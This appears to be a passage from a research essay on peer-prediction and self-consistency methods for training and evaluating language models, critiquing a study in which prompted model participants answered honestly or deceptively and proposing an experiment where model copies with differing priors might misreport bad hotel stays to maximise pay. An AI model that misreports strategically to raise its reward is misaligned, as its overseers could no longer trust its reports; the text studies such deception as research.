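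**Training on a joint answer.** In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have three small models answer a question in turn and combine their responses into one answer, which becomes the training target. A response that already helps to predict the combined answer changes its model's training less than one that does not. On three sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points.

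This method doesn't reward the models for their reports, so it doesn't need a common prior. It relies on the combined answer being better than the individual ones, which Feng and colleagues say is often true in practice. If the models share a mistake, training will reinforce it. Feng and colleagues leave tests on new questions to future work, so the improvement may not carry over to problems outside the training set.

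**Consistency within one model.** *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a single model label a set of examples, such as claims that may be true or false. The method searches for labels that are logically consistent and have high *mutual predictability*,

sum over examples of log P(label | all the other labels).

The consistency requirement matters because if every example had the same label, each label would be easy to predict from the rest, as when all hotel guests say "good". Using these labels instead of human ones, the researchers trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet that performed about as well as a version trained with human supervision.

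*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) compares mutual predictability with the joint probability of all the labels, which is the product of each label's probability given the labels before it. Mutual predictability also uses the later labels to predict the earlier ones. The two measures approximately agree when the later labels add little to what the model has learned from the earlier ones.

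All the probabilities come from one model, so there is no second prior that could differ from the model's. But if the model's beliefs are wrong, the labels may be consistent because they all reflect the same misconception.

**Evaluating written judgements.** Lu and others (2024) use a language model to score written peer reviews against one another. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) extends this approach to judgements written by language models, and scores a text by how much information it shares with another text on the same subject. If a designer only wants to rank finished texts, the writers don't need to share a prior, but the model that estimates the shared information needs accurate probabilities. If she pays writers by the same score, a writer who disagrees with the model about what other texts will contain has the same incentive problem as the hotel guests.

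### Testing disagreement about the prior

Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that peer prediction resists deception better in STEM subjects because priors differ less there, which would make the theorem's constant L₀ smaller, but they did not measure the priors. The same pattern could arise without any difference in priors if STEM questions have more determinate answers or involve reasoning that is more useful to the expert.

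Many of the participants were copies of one model, so they presumably had almost the same beliefs before the prompts told them to be honest or deceptive. The experts' beliefs differed from the participants', probably most for the smallest experts, but the smallest experts often worked best. However, the participants did not choose their answers to maximise their scores. They lied because of their prompts or earlier training, regardless of what they expected their peers to say, so the results do not show that disagreement is harmless.

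Qiu and colleagues present the improvement from adding participants and experts as support for the theorem. But adding either would average out random errors even if everyone shared a prior. The theorem is stated for equal weights, while in the experiments the benefit of adding experts depended on how they were weighted. The benefit grew fastest when each expert's weight was inversely proportional to its size, and under some other weightings, adding experts could make the results worse.

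An experimenter could test the effect of disagreement by training copies of one model on invented hotel records. Each copy's records would use the hotel example's satisfaction rates for each kind of hotel, but a different share of well-run hotels, for example 43%, 62.5%, 86% and 99%. To measure the disagreement directly, she would then tell each copy whether its own stay was good or bad and read off the probability it gives to a peer having had a good one. Because she assigned the stays, she would also know which reports were false.

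She would explain the payments to each copy and let it decide what to report, varying only the priors and the pool of experts. The calculations in the last section give definite predictions for copies that try to maximise their pay:

- With one expert whose prior is 62.5%, the 86% copy will report bad stays as good.
- With a large pool of experts, half at 43% and half at 86%, that copy will tell the truth.
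- The 99% copy will report bad stays as good in both cases.

Some copies might tell the truth out of habit, so she would need a comparison group that receives a fixed payment whatever it reports. She could train another group directly on the scores without explaining the payments. Their priors should matter much less, for the reason given in the last section. If the 99% copies in that group still learned to misreport bad stays, the more likely cause would be a gap between the experts' forecasts and the peers' actual reports.
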